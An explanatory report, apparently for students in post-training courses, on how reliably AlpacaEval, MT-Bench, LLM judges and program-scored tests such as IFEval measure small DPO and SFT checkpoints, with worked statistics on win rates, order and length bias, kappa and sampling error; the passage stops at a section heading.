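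For the first version of AlpacaEval, the developers collected four human choices on each of about 650 pairs of responses. According to the project's PyPI page, a GPT-4 judge matched the majority 69.2% of the time, a single crowd worker 65.7%, and a rule that always picks the longer response 62.2%. A judge can therefore reach much of this agreement without understanding the responses. A Llama 3 70B judge, closely related to the one in CS336, matched the majority 67.5% of the time but chose the longer response 79% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4. Length control therefore matters even more with a judge that a student can run locally. Win rates from such a judge also can't be compared with those on the official leaderboard, even with the same prompts and opponent.

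Researchers have also checked both benchmarks against Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Across 38 models, Dubois and colleagues found that AlpacaEval's raw win rate had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the Arena, and its length-controlled win rate 0.98. With so few models, the improvement could still be partly luck (p = 0.07).

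When models vary widely in quality, a benchmark's rank correlation mainly reflects whether it correctly orders the models that are far apart. If 38 models are listed in their true order and the first is swapped with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all 19 pairs are in the wrong order, yet the rank correlation is still 0.996. A correlation of 0.98 therefore provides almost no evidence that a benchmark can order two checkpoints of one small model.

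LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), a post by the group behind Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, compares benchmarks on 20 leading models. MT-Bench and length-controlled AlpacaEval both had rank correlations of about 0.91 with the Arena. But only 22.6% of model pairs had non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals on MT-Bench, compared with 83.2% on AlpacaEval. The smallest model with a published size had 7 billion parameters.

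Checkpoints of one model are also hard to compare because they often differ mainly in length and style. The closest analogue in the validation work is the experiment that instructed the same model to be concise or detailed. Even after length control, the concise version scored 8 points lower than the standard one. Some of that loss may be deserved, because a short response can leave out useful material, but a student cannot tell how much from the score.

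### The floor effect

A floor effect occurs when nearly every model tested scores close to the minimum, so that real differences hardly show. This happens in AlpacaEval 2 when the opponent wins almost every comparison. In March 2024, the bottom five models on the leaderboard, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, had raw win rates between 1.8% and 3.5%. Guanaco 13B led Falcon 7B Instruct 3.5% to 2.1% before length control and trailed it 3.0% to 4.0% afterwards. At this level, the order can depend more on length control than on the judge's preferences.

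Smaller models can also score near the bottom of the scale. On Arena-Hard, a later benchmark with GPT-4 as the opponent, LMSYS reported 3.0% for Google's Gemma 2B Instruct, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 3.7%. But some small models score much higher. Wizwand's *Preference Alignment on AlpacaEval weighted gpt4 turbo 2.0*, a page that collects published results, lists a 2026 entry for the newer Gemma 2 2B Instruct after further training with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, and its length-controlled rate was 36.0%. That model started from Google's instruction tuning, which a student who begins with a base model doesn't have. The student should therefore check the SFT model's score before relying on the benchmark.

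Suppose the SFT model scores 3% and the DPO model 4%. On 805 prompts that is about 24 wins against 32, a difference of eight answers. If the outcomes are independent wins and losses, the standard error of the difference is

sqrt[(0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96)/805] = 0.0092, or about 0.9 points

The 1-point gain is barely larger than its standard error, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 2.8 points. The student would need about 2,700 prompts for a gain of this size to equal two standard errors.

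This calculation ignores that both checkpoints answered the same prompts. If the DPO model keeps all 24 wins and adds eight, every change is in its favour, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If it gains 20 wins and loses 12, the net gain is still eight, but its standard error is 5.7 answers and the evidence is weak. Instead of comparing two separate error bars, students should use a paired t-test, as AlpacaEval's developers do, because it accounts for the shared prompts and also works with fractional preferences. With only about 30 wins, they can also read each one to see whether the model answered well or won only because GPT-4 Turbo answered badly.

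### Choosing the comparison model

The first version of AlpacaEval compared models with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Alpaca 7B won 26.5% of those comparisons, ten times its rate against GPT-4 Turbo, which later replaced text-davinci-003 as the opponent. The judge also changed, but most of the drop is probably due to the stronger opponent. The developers wanted a harder benchmark that better reflected the best models of the time, but the change made it less informative about weak models.

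The Bradley–Terry model can show how much a student would gain by choosing an opponent closer in strength to their own model. An improvement that raises the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 3% to 4% adds about 0.3 to the model's reward on the Bradley–Terry scale. The table applies the same improvement to other opponents, again with 805 prompts and independent wins and losses. The 30% starting win rate against the instruct model is an assumption.

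| Comparison model | Question that the win rate answers | SFT model | DPO model | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | How close is the model to a strong commercial assistant? | 3% | 4% | 1.1 |
| An instruct model of the same size | Does the student's training compete with a company's? | 30% | 37% | 2.8 |
| The student's own SFT model | Did preference training improve the responses? | 50% by definition | 57% | 4.2 |

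The regression behind AlpacaEval can also predict a win rate between any two models on its leaderboard, but here the prediction is too imprecise to show which model is better. From scores of 3% and 4% against GPT-4 Turbo, the predicted win rate of the DPO model over the SFT model is 57%, with an interval from roughly 44% to 70%. Comparing the two models directly on the same 805 prompts narrows the interval to between 54% and 61%.

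A strong fixed opponent still has advantages. GPT-4 Turbo's responses are the same for every student, so two groups can compare their results if they also use the same judge. Ten checkpoints need only ten sets of comparisons against a fixed opponent, whereas comparing them all with each other takes 45. A fixed opponent also avoids the misleading win rates that a weak baseline can produce. A DPO model that beats a badly trained SFT model 60% of the time may still be a poor assistant, and if a student improves the SFT stage, the DPO model's win rate against it may fall even though the final model is better.

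Comparing the DPO model with the SFT model also has a weakness, because the two write similar responses and GPT-4 agreed with people least on close pairs. DPO may have made the responses longer, so part of the 57% could be length bias. The larger gain in standard errors makes a change in the judge's preference easier to detect, but it is not evidence that people would share that preference.

The usual course question is whether DPO improved on SFT, so the SFT model is the better main opponent, with GPT-4 Turbo as a secondary one to show the absolute level. The AlpacaEval software accepts any file of responses as the opponent's, but the published prompt difficulties are for comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. A student who changes the opponent can fit a simpler regression with only θ and φ, and report σ(θ) next to the raw win rate.

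### Use in 2026

AlpacaEval's developers have largely stopped maintaining its leaderboard. Klu, a software company, notes in *What is AlpacaEval?* that the leaderboard's official file dates from 27 December 2024 and contains no frontier models from 2026. The stored responses from GPT-4 Turbo will remain usable, but the official judge depends on OpenAI continuing to offer that model.

Researchers still report results on both benchmarks. A mid-2026 copy of the results tracker Wizwand shows recent additions for AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, although the dates may reflect when the site added the results, not when anyone ran the tests. Papers on preference-training methods have reason to keep using the benchmarks, because they need figures comparable with earlier work. MT-Bench is also still somewhat useful for checking a local judge, because the Stanford AIMS Lab's *MT-Bench* page lists GPT-4's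 grades for 34 models with the full answers.

LMSYS introduced Arena-Hard in 2024 as a stronger alternative to MT-Bench. It has 500 difficult prompts drawn from Chatbot Arena, and the judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 twice, once in each order. It separated 87.4% of pairs among the 20 leading models. It can be less useful than MT-Bench for a small model, because harder prompts and a strong opponent push the score towards zero. Llama 2 7B Chat scored only 4.6%. The 2026 project in the course CSE 5525 prescribes neither AlpacaEval nor MT-Bench and relies largely on tests that a program can score.

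## Experiments on the reliability of model judges

Besides comparing judges with human votes, researchers test them by changing something that should not matter and counting how many verdicts change.

### Swapping the order of two answers

A model judge's choice between two answers can depend on which one comes first. To test for this, researchers submit each pair twice, once in each order. A judge that picks the first answer both times has given inconsistent verdicts.

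*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, some released as late as March 2026, on human-rated answer pairs from MT-Bench and 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used LLMBar, where one answer follows the instruction better and the other has a misleading surface appeal. Three other papers ran the same test on different material: *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) on 1,120 answer pairs, *LLMAdBench* (2026) on answers that contain advertising, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) on long texts.

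| Experiment | Pairs | Judge | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench | Median of 16 judges | 9% |
| | | Llama 3.3 70B | 8% |
| | JudgeBench | Median of 16 judges | 17% |
| | | Llama 3.3 70B | 25% |
| Yang and colleagues | LLMBar | MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 12–15% |
| | | Qwen3 1.7B | 32% |
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Answer pairs | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% |
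| | | Qwen3 4B | 44% |
| | | Llama 3 8B | 76% |
| *LLMAdBench* | Answers with advertising | Mean of eight judges | 31% |
| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* | Long texts (WP-Bench) | GPT-4o-mini | 79% |

A judge that chose at random and never declared a tie would contradict itself on half the pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Contradiction rates well above 50%, like those of Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, therefore mean that position decided most of the verdicts. Norman and colleagues report that earlier studies found rates of 25% to 50%. Strong judges now have lower rates on MT-Bench, but their rates rise again on harder material.

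The direction of a model's bias can also change between experiments. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used article summaries, GPT-4o-mini chose the same position twice on 300 pairs, 273 times favouring the second. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that the same model favoured the first position on 21 of 29 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed only a slight bias on MT-Bench, but on the summaries it chose the second position in 794 of the 795 pairs where it picked the same position twice. Students therefore have to measure order bias with their own prompts and models' answers.

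Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no order bias in five judges, including Llama 3.3 70B, when the two answers in each pair were identical. This seems to contradict the results above, but a judge could easily recognise a tie between identical answers. Two checkpoints of one model usually write similar but not identical answers, which is a harder case.

### Fifty pairs judged in both orders

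Suppose a student compares a DPO model with its SFT model on 50 prompts and gives the judge each pair of responses in both orders. The numbers are invented.

| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| DPO answer wins both times | 20 |
| SFT answer wins both times | 14 |
| First answer shown wins both times | 12 |
| Second answer shown wins both times | 4 |

The judge is consistent on 34 of 50 pairs (68%). If the student had always shown the DPO answer first, the DPO model would have won 20 + 12 = 32 comparisons (64%). With the SFT answer always first, it would have won 20 + 4 = 24 (48%). Counting the 16 inconsistent pairs as ties worth half a win gives (20 + 8)/50 = 56%. The standard error of this figure is 5.8 points, so 50 pairs are not enough to show that DPO helped.

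The student then asks a person to label the same pairs, with ties allowed:

| | Person: DPO | Person: tie | Person: SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: DPO | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge: tie | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Judge: SFT | 3 | 2 | 9 |

They agree on 14 + 6 + 9 = 29 pairs, or 58%. Some of this agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa removes:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

- κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.
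- pₒ is the observed share of agreement, here 0.58.
- pₑ is the share expected if each rater gave out the same number of each label at random. Here it is (20 × 22 + 16 × 11 + 14 × 17)/50² = 0.34.

Kappa is therefore 0.36. With only 50 pairs, its standard error is about 0.11, so the true value could easily be 0.2 or 0.5. If the student drops every pair that either rater called a tie, agreement rises to 23 of 29, or 79%, and kappa rises to 0.57. A student who reports agreement should say how they handled ties, because dropping them raises both figures without any change in the judge.

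This affects published figures too. Norman and colleagues found that agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance can't account for all of it, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70, not the 0.5 or so they report. Their agreement percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, while their kappas apparently include them, which would explain much of the rest.

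The win rate can still be accurate when kappa is low. In the example, the person's labels give the DPO model a win rate of 55%, almost the same as the judge's 56%, because the judge's errors nearly cancel. Kappa measures agreement on individual pairs, but the win rate is biased only when the errors favour one model.

### Longer and better-formatted answers

Length and formatting can produce such one-sided errors because preference training often changes both. Soumik built pairs of answers that isolate each factor. In 50 pairs, the second answer was an expanded version of the first, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In another set, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other plain prose. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer or formatted answer minus the share in which it prefers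 the other.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The four judges other than GPT-4o chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, whereas two annotators who compared 30 of the formatting pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. This suggests that people finding formatted text easier to read may not fully explain the judges' preference. The human sample is small, but the gap is wide for most of these judges.

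If a student uses Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and it never returns a tie, a score of +0.44 would mean that the longer answer wins 72% of the time. If DPO only added this kind of padding to a quarter of the answers, the win rate over the SFT model would rise from 50% to 55.5% with no improvement in content. The length-controlled win rate corrects for part of this effect but not for formatting.

Norman and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that length bias has become a much smaller practical concern. Across MT-Bench pairs, they found that the correlation between difference in length and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length, so this correlation does not isolate the effect of padding. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the lowest correlations in their study and the strongest length preference in Soumik's. Soumik's controlled pairs are better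 evidence for a student whose model has become wordier, although a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all the padding.

### A judge's own answers and those of its relatives

Judges also tend to favour their own answers. This is hard to measure, because a good model's answers may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting a trusted "gold" score for the same answer from the judge's score. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how other judges rank it. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, even if it rarely put them first. In *UDA* (2025), which used Arena-Hard prompts, the effect ranged from −38% to +90% relative to other judges, so some models underrate their own answers.

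Style may account for most of judges' preference for their own output. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues asked ten models to judge sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list, which leaves no room for writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true. In the medical study, however, showing the authors' names slightly reduced the bias. Hiding names is therefore sensible but does little about a preference for familiar style.

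A judge could also favour related models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), nine of twelve comparisons between different Qwen-based models showed a within-family preference. Those judges assessed tasks with images, so the result is only indirect evidence for text. In CS336, the judge and the student's model are both Llama models, so a family preference would raise the student's score. Self-preference would lower it with AlpacaEval's official judge, which is also the opponent. Comparing a DPO model with its SFT model avoids most of this bias because both come from the same base model. Some could remain if DPO moves the model's style closer to the judge's.

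### Judging the same pair again

A judge may give different verdicts on the same input. Yagubyan submitted 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini at the default temperature, a setting that lets the output vary. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The median was lower, at 4% to 6%, because most pairs were stable and a few had nearly even splits. The answer order varied at random between trials, so some of these differences came from order bias.

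Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation in a model judge's grades but does not always remove it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three judges each graded 15 legal essays three times at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus gave effectively identical grades each time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied.

Yagubyan recommends about 11 votes per pair for the majority verdict to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time. A student who wants an average win rate rarely needs this, because repeated votes on one prompt reduce only the judge's random variation, while the same number of calls on different prompts also reduces the error from prompt sampling. Repeated votes make more sense when the prompt set is fixed or when the student wants to discuss particular examples. Random variation can still hide small differences. In *MÖVE*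 (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, the uncertainty from GPT-4o-mini's variation was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models.

A judge's stability is not evidence of its accuracy. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of the judges, 0.992, but also the strongest order bias: it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time.

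### When the answers come from small models

Most of the experiments above used competent answers, but a judge that grades a course model must often choose between two answers that differ slightly, contain serious errors or include broken text.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) studied how reliability changes with the gap in quality between two texts. The study needed texts with known human rankings, so it used 200 school reading passages and 200 student essays instead of model outputs. On the reading passages, Gemma 3 12B kept its verdict after the order of the texts was swapped on 96% of the pairs that people had rated furthest apart, but on only 57% of the closest pairs. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 96% and 66%.

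They argue that errors on close pairs matter little for a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by |Δ|, the difference in strength between the two texts, so reversing a close verdict barely changes it. Across 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on distant pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking, compared with 0.25 for consistency on close pairs. This is reassuring for someone who ranks many texts, but much less so for a student comparing two checkpoints. If most of the checkpoints' answers are close in strength, there are few distant pairs to make up for the errors.

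Random errors also pull a win rate towards 50%. If people would prefer the DPO model's answers 57% of the time, and a judge matches them on 70% of pairs regardless of which model they prefer, the judge's expected win rate is

0.57 × 0.70 + 0.43 × 0.30 = 0.528

On 805 prompts, a true win rate of 57% is about four standard errors above 50%, but 52.8% is only 1.6 above. A student who saw 52.8% could easily conclude that DPO had done nothing. In practice, the judge's errors may also favour one model, which could make the win rate too high.

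None of these experiments isolates pairs in which both answers are wrong, although such pairs are common when a small model attempts arithmetic or obscure facts. JudgeBench and LLMBar exclude them by design, because each pair has a better answer. Related results suggest that a judge will probably pick a winner anyway, and length or formatting may decide which. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs and declared a tie on only 3.9%, even though the prompt allowed ties. *Judging the Judges* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as Soumik's, found that judges detect completely wrong answers more reliably than partly wrong ones, and that judges, especially smaller ones, tend to accept an answer when in doubt. On questions with a definite answer, a student should check correctness separately before counting a win as progress.

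There is slightly more evidence on truncated and repetitive text. Soumik cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length, and Llama 3.3 70B preferred the complete version in 22 of the 25 pairs (88%). *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damaged ten good English answers in five ways, including deleting the last sentences and repeating earlier ones. The judge, a compressed Qwen2.5 7B, preferred the original in 81.5% of cases overall. It chose the version padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 judgments (7.5%). These results suggest that even a small judge can detect obvious damage when the other answer is intact, but the samples are tiny.

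These experiments also don't show what happens when both answers repeat themselves. Older evidence is less encouraging. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), added repetition hardly lowered GPT-3.5's scores, and human annotators overlooked it too. Model judges have also given high scores to text with no useful content, so a good score does not guarantee that the answers make sense. Repeated phrases and unfinished answers are easy to count with a script and report next to the win rate.

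Model judges detect fluent but false answers less reliably than visibly damaged ones. The closest tests of this are JudgeBench and LLMBar. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct answer 66% of the time on JudgeBench, and it chose the better answer 66.5% of the time on LLMBar in Soumik's experiment. Random guessing would score 50%. JudgeBench questions are difficult, and the false statements of a model with one billion parameters may be easier to spot, so 66% is not a reliable estimate of the judge's accuracy in a course project, which none of the experiments here measured directly.

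### Llama 3.3 70B and smaller judges

Courses also save money by using a smaller model as the judge, which adds further errors. Norman and colleagues give comparable figures for several judges. The table shows each judge's agreement with the benchmark's labels, with kappa in brackets. RewardBench consists of pairs with one chosen and one rejected response.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Order bias |
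|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% (0.489) | 95.6% (0.875) | 94.3% (0.879) | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% (0.451) | 66.7% (0.309) | 88.3% (0.745) | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% (0.465) | 66.4% (0.283) | 89.2% (0.769) | 0.057 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.0% (0.406) | 64.5% (0.289) | 82.9% (0.616) | 0.192 |

Order bias is the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first position wins.

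Llama 3.3 70B does almost as well as GPT-4o on these benchmarks. It predicts human preferences about as well as the best judges of 2026, ranking fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, but it is far worse than they are at recognising correct answers, ranking twentieth on JudgeBench. A student can therefore rely on it more for comparing tone and general helpfulness than for comparing accuracy.

Even the MT-Bench figures measure agreement with people on answers from older, mostly larger models. Stanford does not report how well Llama 3.3 70B agrees with people on answers from the Stanford assignment.

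Below 70 billion parameters, results depend heavily on the task. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 judges of different sizes:

| Judge | LLMBar | Chatbot Arena votes | PandaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 46.3% | 62.5% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.8% | 68.8% | 76.9% |

The larger judge brought no gain on PandaLM, a set of human-labelled pairs covering a broad range of tasks. On LLMBar, the 1.7B judge was slightly less accurate than chance, while the 4B judge reached 61.7%. Of all the differences between neighbouring sizes, only those between 1.7B and 4B on LLMBar and on Arena votes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that several judges with at least 32 billion parameters, and a few smaller ones such as Qwen2.5 14B, agreed strongly with people on basic quality and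 security tasks.

A weak judge can still recover much of a ranking. In Brocai and Becker's experiment, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the reading-passage pairs when their order was swapped. Its final ranking still correlated with the human one at 0.68, compared with 0.83 for the 12B version. The 2024 *Judging the Judges* likewise found that cheap judges could rank models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, despite much lower agreement on individual answers. This works when a judge makes similar errors on every model and the models differ enough. Two checkpoints may fail both conditions if one is wordier than the other.

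Small judges are also poorly suited to grading answers one at a time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 pairs from Tülu's preference data. Most responses received high scores, and a Llama 70B judge gave the preferred answer a strictly higher grade on a five-point scale only 50.1% of the time. Many of the other pairs were ties, so the judge was not just guessing. In pairwise comparisons, a judge must choose. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 gave both answers the same grade in two thirds of the pairs, but picked the better answer 78.5% of the time when it compared the tied answers directly.

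### What the remedies achieve

Judging in both orders, with contradictions as ties, is the most common remedy. Soumik measured its effect on agreement with the benchmark's labels, along with a generic rubric, step-by-step reasoning and a combination of all three. For Llama 3.3 70B the results were:

| Method | MT-Bench, 400 pairs | LLMBar, about 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 65.0% | 66.5% |
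| Both orders, contradictions as ties | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Rubric | 67.2% | 58.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.0% | 70.5% |
| All three combined | 69.5% | 53.5% |

On MT-Bench, only the combination gave this judge a statistically significant gain, and that gain was no longer significant after correction for the study's 20 comparisons. LLMBar has no tied labels, so every tie counts as an error, which largely explains why using both orders looks harmful there. Using both orders still removes the advantage of being shown first, but it can't recover a preference that the judge never detected. A win rate counts a tie as half a point for each side, so if most pairs end as ties, it will be close to 50% even when one model is better.

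Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from a Qwen3 judge had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on LLMBar. Five votes raised the accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B only from 46.3% to 48.2%. In their fitted statistical model, the majority of five votes from a judge that is right 70% of the time would be right 84% of the time if the errors were independent, but still about 70% with a correlation of 0.95. The gain from combining models from different families was also smaller than independence would predict. A second judge is more useful for checking whether the result depends on the first than for adding a vote.

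The evidence for rubrics is mixed. Soumik's rubric, which covered accuracy, relevance and other general qualities, helped Llama slightly on one benchmark and hurt it on the other. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, removing the rubric did not weaken self-preference, which suggests that the rubric did not cause it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* reports that added guidance, such as worked examples, improved most judges with at least 14 billion parameters, but most smaller ones could not use it. A rubric written for one task may do better than a generic one, but a student should test it on labelled pairs first.

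There is stronger evidence for giving the judge the correct answer in its prompt. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o as a judge and gave it the right and wrong answer to each question. Two of the paper's authors also labelled 235 responses by hand, and GPT-4o's agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.81 for one and 0.73 for the other. The questions had known answers, so this result does not carry over to open-ended writing.

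Step-by-step reasoning only partly reduced model judges' preference for markdown, for example from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4, so formatting needs a separate fix. Soumik recommends removing markdown from both answers before judging, which a short script can do.

The most direct way to check a judge is to have a person label a sample from the student's own comparison. Stanford's CS336 has students do a limited version of this by reading ten losing answers. If the judge were wrong about one loss in five, a sample of ten would contain no mistakes 11% of the time. The sample also contains no wins, so students can't use it to find wins the judge awarded wrongly. Labelling a random sample of wins, losses and ties before seeing the judge's verdicts would tell the student more for the same effort.

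People also disagree with each other, which limits how high kappa can go. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a benchmark of whether models give in to bad arguments, two people had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on 30 items, while their kappas with the judge were 0.41 and 0.47. A kappa of 0.4 would look poor without the human comparison, so two students should label some of the same pairs if possible.

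A labelled sample can also correct the win rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and *DIAL* (2026) combines several judges, corrected for order, with a limited number of human comparisons. Without ties, the simplest correction is

p = (w − f)/(t − f)

- p is the estimated win rate according to people.
- w is the win rate according to the judge.
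- t is the share of people's wins for the DPO model that the judge also calls wins.
- f is the share of people's losses for the DPO model that the judge calls wins.

In the 50-pair example, 29 pairs have no tie from either rater, which gives t = 14/17 = 0.82 and f = 3/12 = 0.25. If the judge reported a win rate of 55% on a larger set, the corrected figure would be 52%. But f comes from only 12 pairs, and its uncertainty alone gives the corrected figure a standard error of about 10 points. Fifty labels can reveal a badly biased judge, but they are too few to correct a small gain. If the judge and the person differ as much as they do in the example, measuring the judge's bias to within 3 points would take nearly 900 labelled pairs, enough for the student to report the human win rate directly.

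## Instruction-following and fixed-answer tests scored by a program

A short program can count the words in a response, look for a required phrase or compare a final number with the correct one. IFEval uses such checks for instructions about the form of a response, and MMLU and GSM8K use them for questions with fixed answers. These tests avoid the biases of a model judge, need little computation beyond generating the responses, and always score the same text the same way. But a program checks only the properties that someone has written a rule for, so it can pass a useless answer or fail a correct one in an unexpected format.

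### Four scores from one set of responses

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts. Each prompt combines a task, such as writing an email, with one to three instructions that code can check. The instructions come in 25 types, including word limits, required or forbidden keywords, a fixed number of bullet points, JSON format, and a ban on commas. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 305 prompts contain one instruction, 179 contain two and 57 contain three, for a total of 834.

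Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model follows every instruction. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of instructions it follows across all prompts. Both can be scored strictly or loosely. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also checks the seven versions made by deleting the markdown asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. An instruction passes loose scoring if any of the eight versions satisfies it.

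Suppose a prompt asks for a description of the water cycle that uses no commas, has fewer than 30 words and ends with the exact phrase "That is the cycle." The model writes "Sure, here it is:" on the first line and "Water evaporates from the sea and forms clouds. It falls as rain and rivers carry it back. That is the cycle." on the second. It puts the last sentence in bold, with two asterisks on each side.

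| Instruction | Strict | Loose | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | Fail | Pass | The only comma is in the first line |
| Fewer than 30 words | Pass | Pass | The response has 25 words |
| Exact closing phrase | Fail | Pass | Asterisks follow the final full stop |

The response scores 0 on prompt-level strict accuracy, 1/3 on instruction-level strict accuracy, and 1 on both loose measures. Loose scoring seems fair here, but it can also pass responses that really did fail. If the limit had been "fewer than 25 words", the response would have broken it but still passed the loose check, because deleting the first line leaves 21 words. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat loose accuracy as a complement to strict accuracy.

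If a model follows each instruction with probability q, independently of the others, it passes a prompt with k instructions with probability qᵏ. This formula fits the original IFEval results well. Google's PaLM 2 S had an instruction-level strict accuracy of 55.8%, which, given the number of instructions in each IFEval prompt, predicts a prompt-level accuracy of 43.6%, close to the measured 43.1%. Independence did not hold on *ComplexIF* (2026), a harder multi-turn benchmark. Models beat the qᵏ prediction there by 3 points with two constraints and 6 points with three, so their failures tended to occur in the same tasks. Because failures can cluster in this way, it is safer to base a standard error for IFEval on its 541 prompts than on its 834 instructions.

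Papers differ in which score they report. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the Allen Institute for AI's open post-training recipe, uses prompt-level loose accuracy. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four scores. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a study of a DPO variant, reports both prompt-level scores but adds a system prompt that tells the model to follow every constraint exactly. PaLM 2 S scored from 43.1% to 59.1% depending only on the measure. A student's score is therefore comparable only with scores that use the same measure and prompt.

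### Published scores and sampling error

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports IFEval scores for several models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also introduces IFBench, which uses different instructions.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
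| Tülu 3 8B, final | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 31.3 | Not given |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 16.7 | Not given |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO and constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base after constraint training | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

The table has no scores for base models because Pyatkin and colleagues did not evaluate models without a chat template, the fixed pattern of markers that separates a user's message from the response. A student can test a base model with a plain-text prompt instead, but the difference between its score and the SFT model's will reflect the new prompt as well as the training.

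With 541 prompts, the standard error is 2.1 points for a score of 50% and 1.7 points for a score of 80%. The 8.3-point gain from DPO in the table is more than three standard errors, even ignoring that both models answered the same prompts. A typical student result could be much less clear. If DPO turns 40 failures into passes and 24 passes into failures, the net gain is 3.0 points with a standard error of 1.5, which is borderline evidence of an improvement.

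All the models in the table are at the top of the size range for courses. Pyatkin and colleagues note that leading models with as few as 2 billion parameters score above 80%, so small models do not necessarily hit a floor effect here. But those are finished models from large developers, and a student who trains a 0.5B model from its base version shouldn't expect similar scores. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), on training a Finnish model, counts 31 IFEval prompts that require a response in a language other than English, so a model that can write only English cannot score above 94.3%.

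### Instructions that the model has not practised

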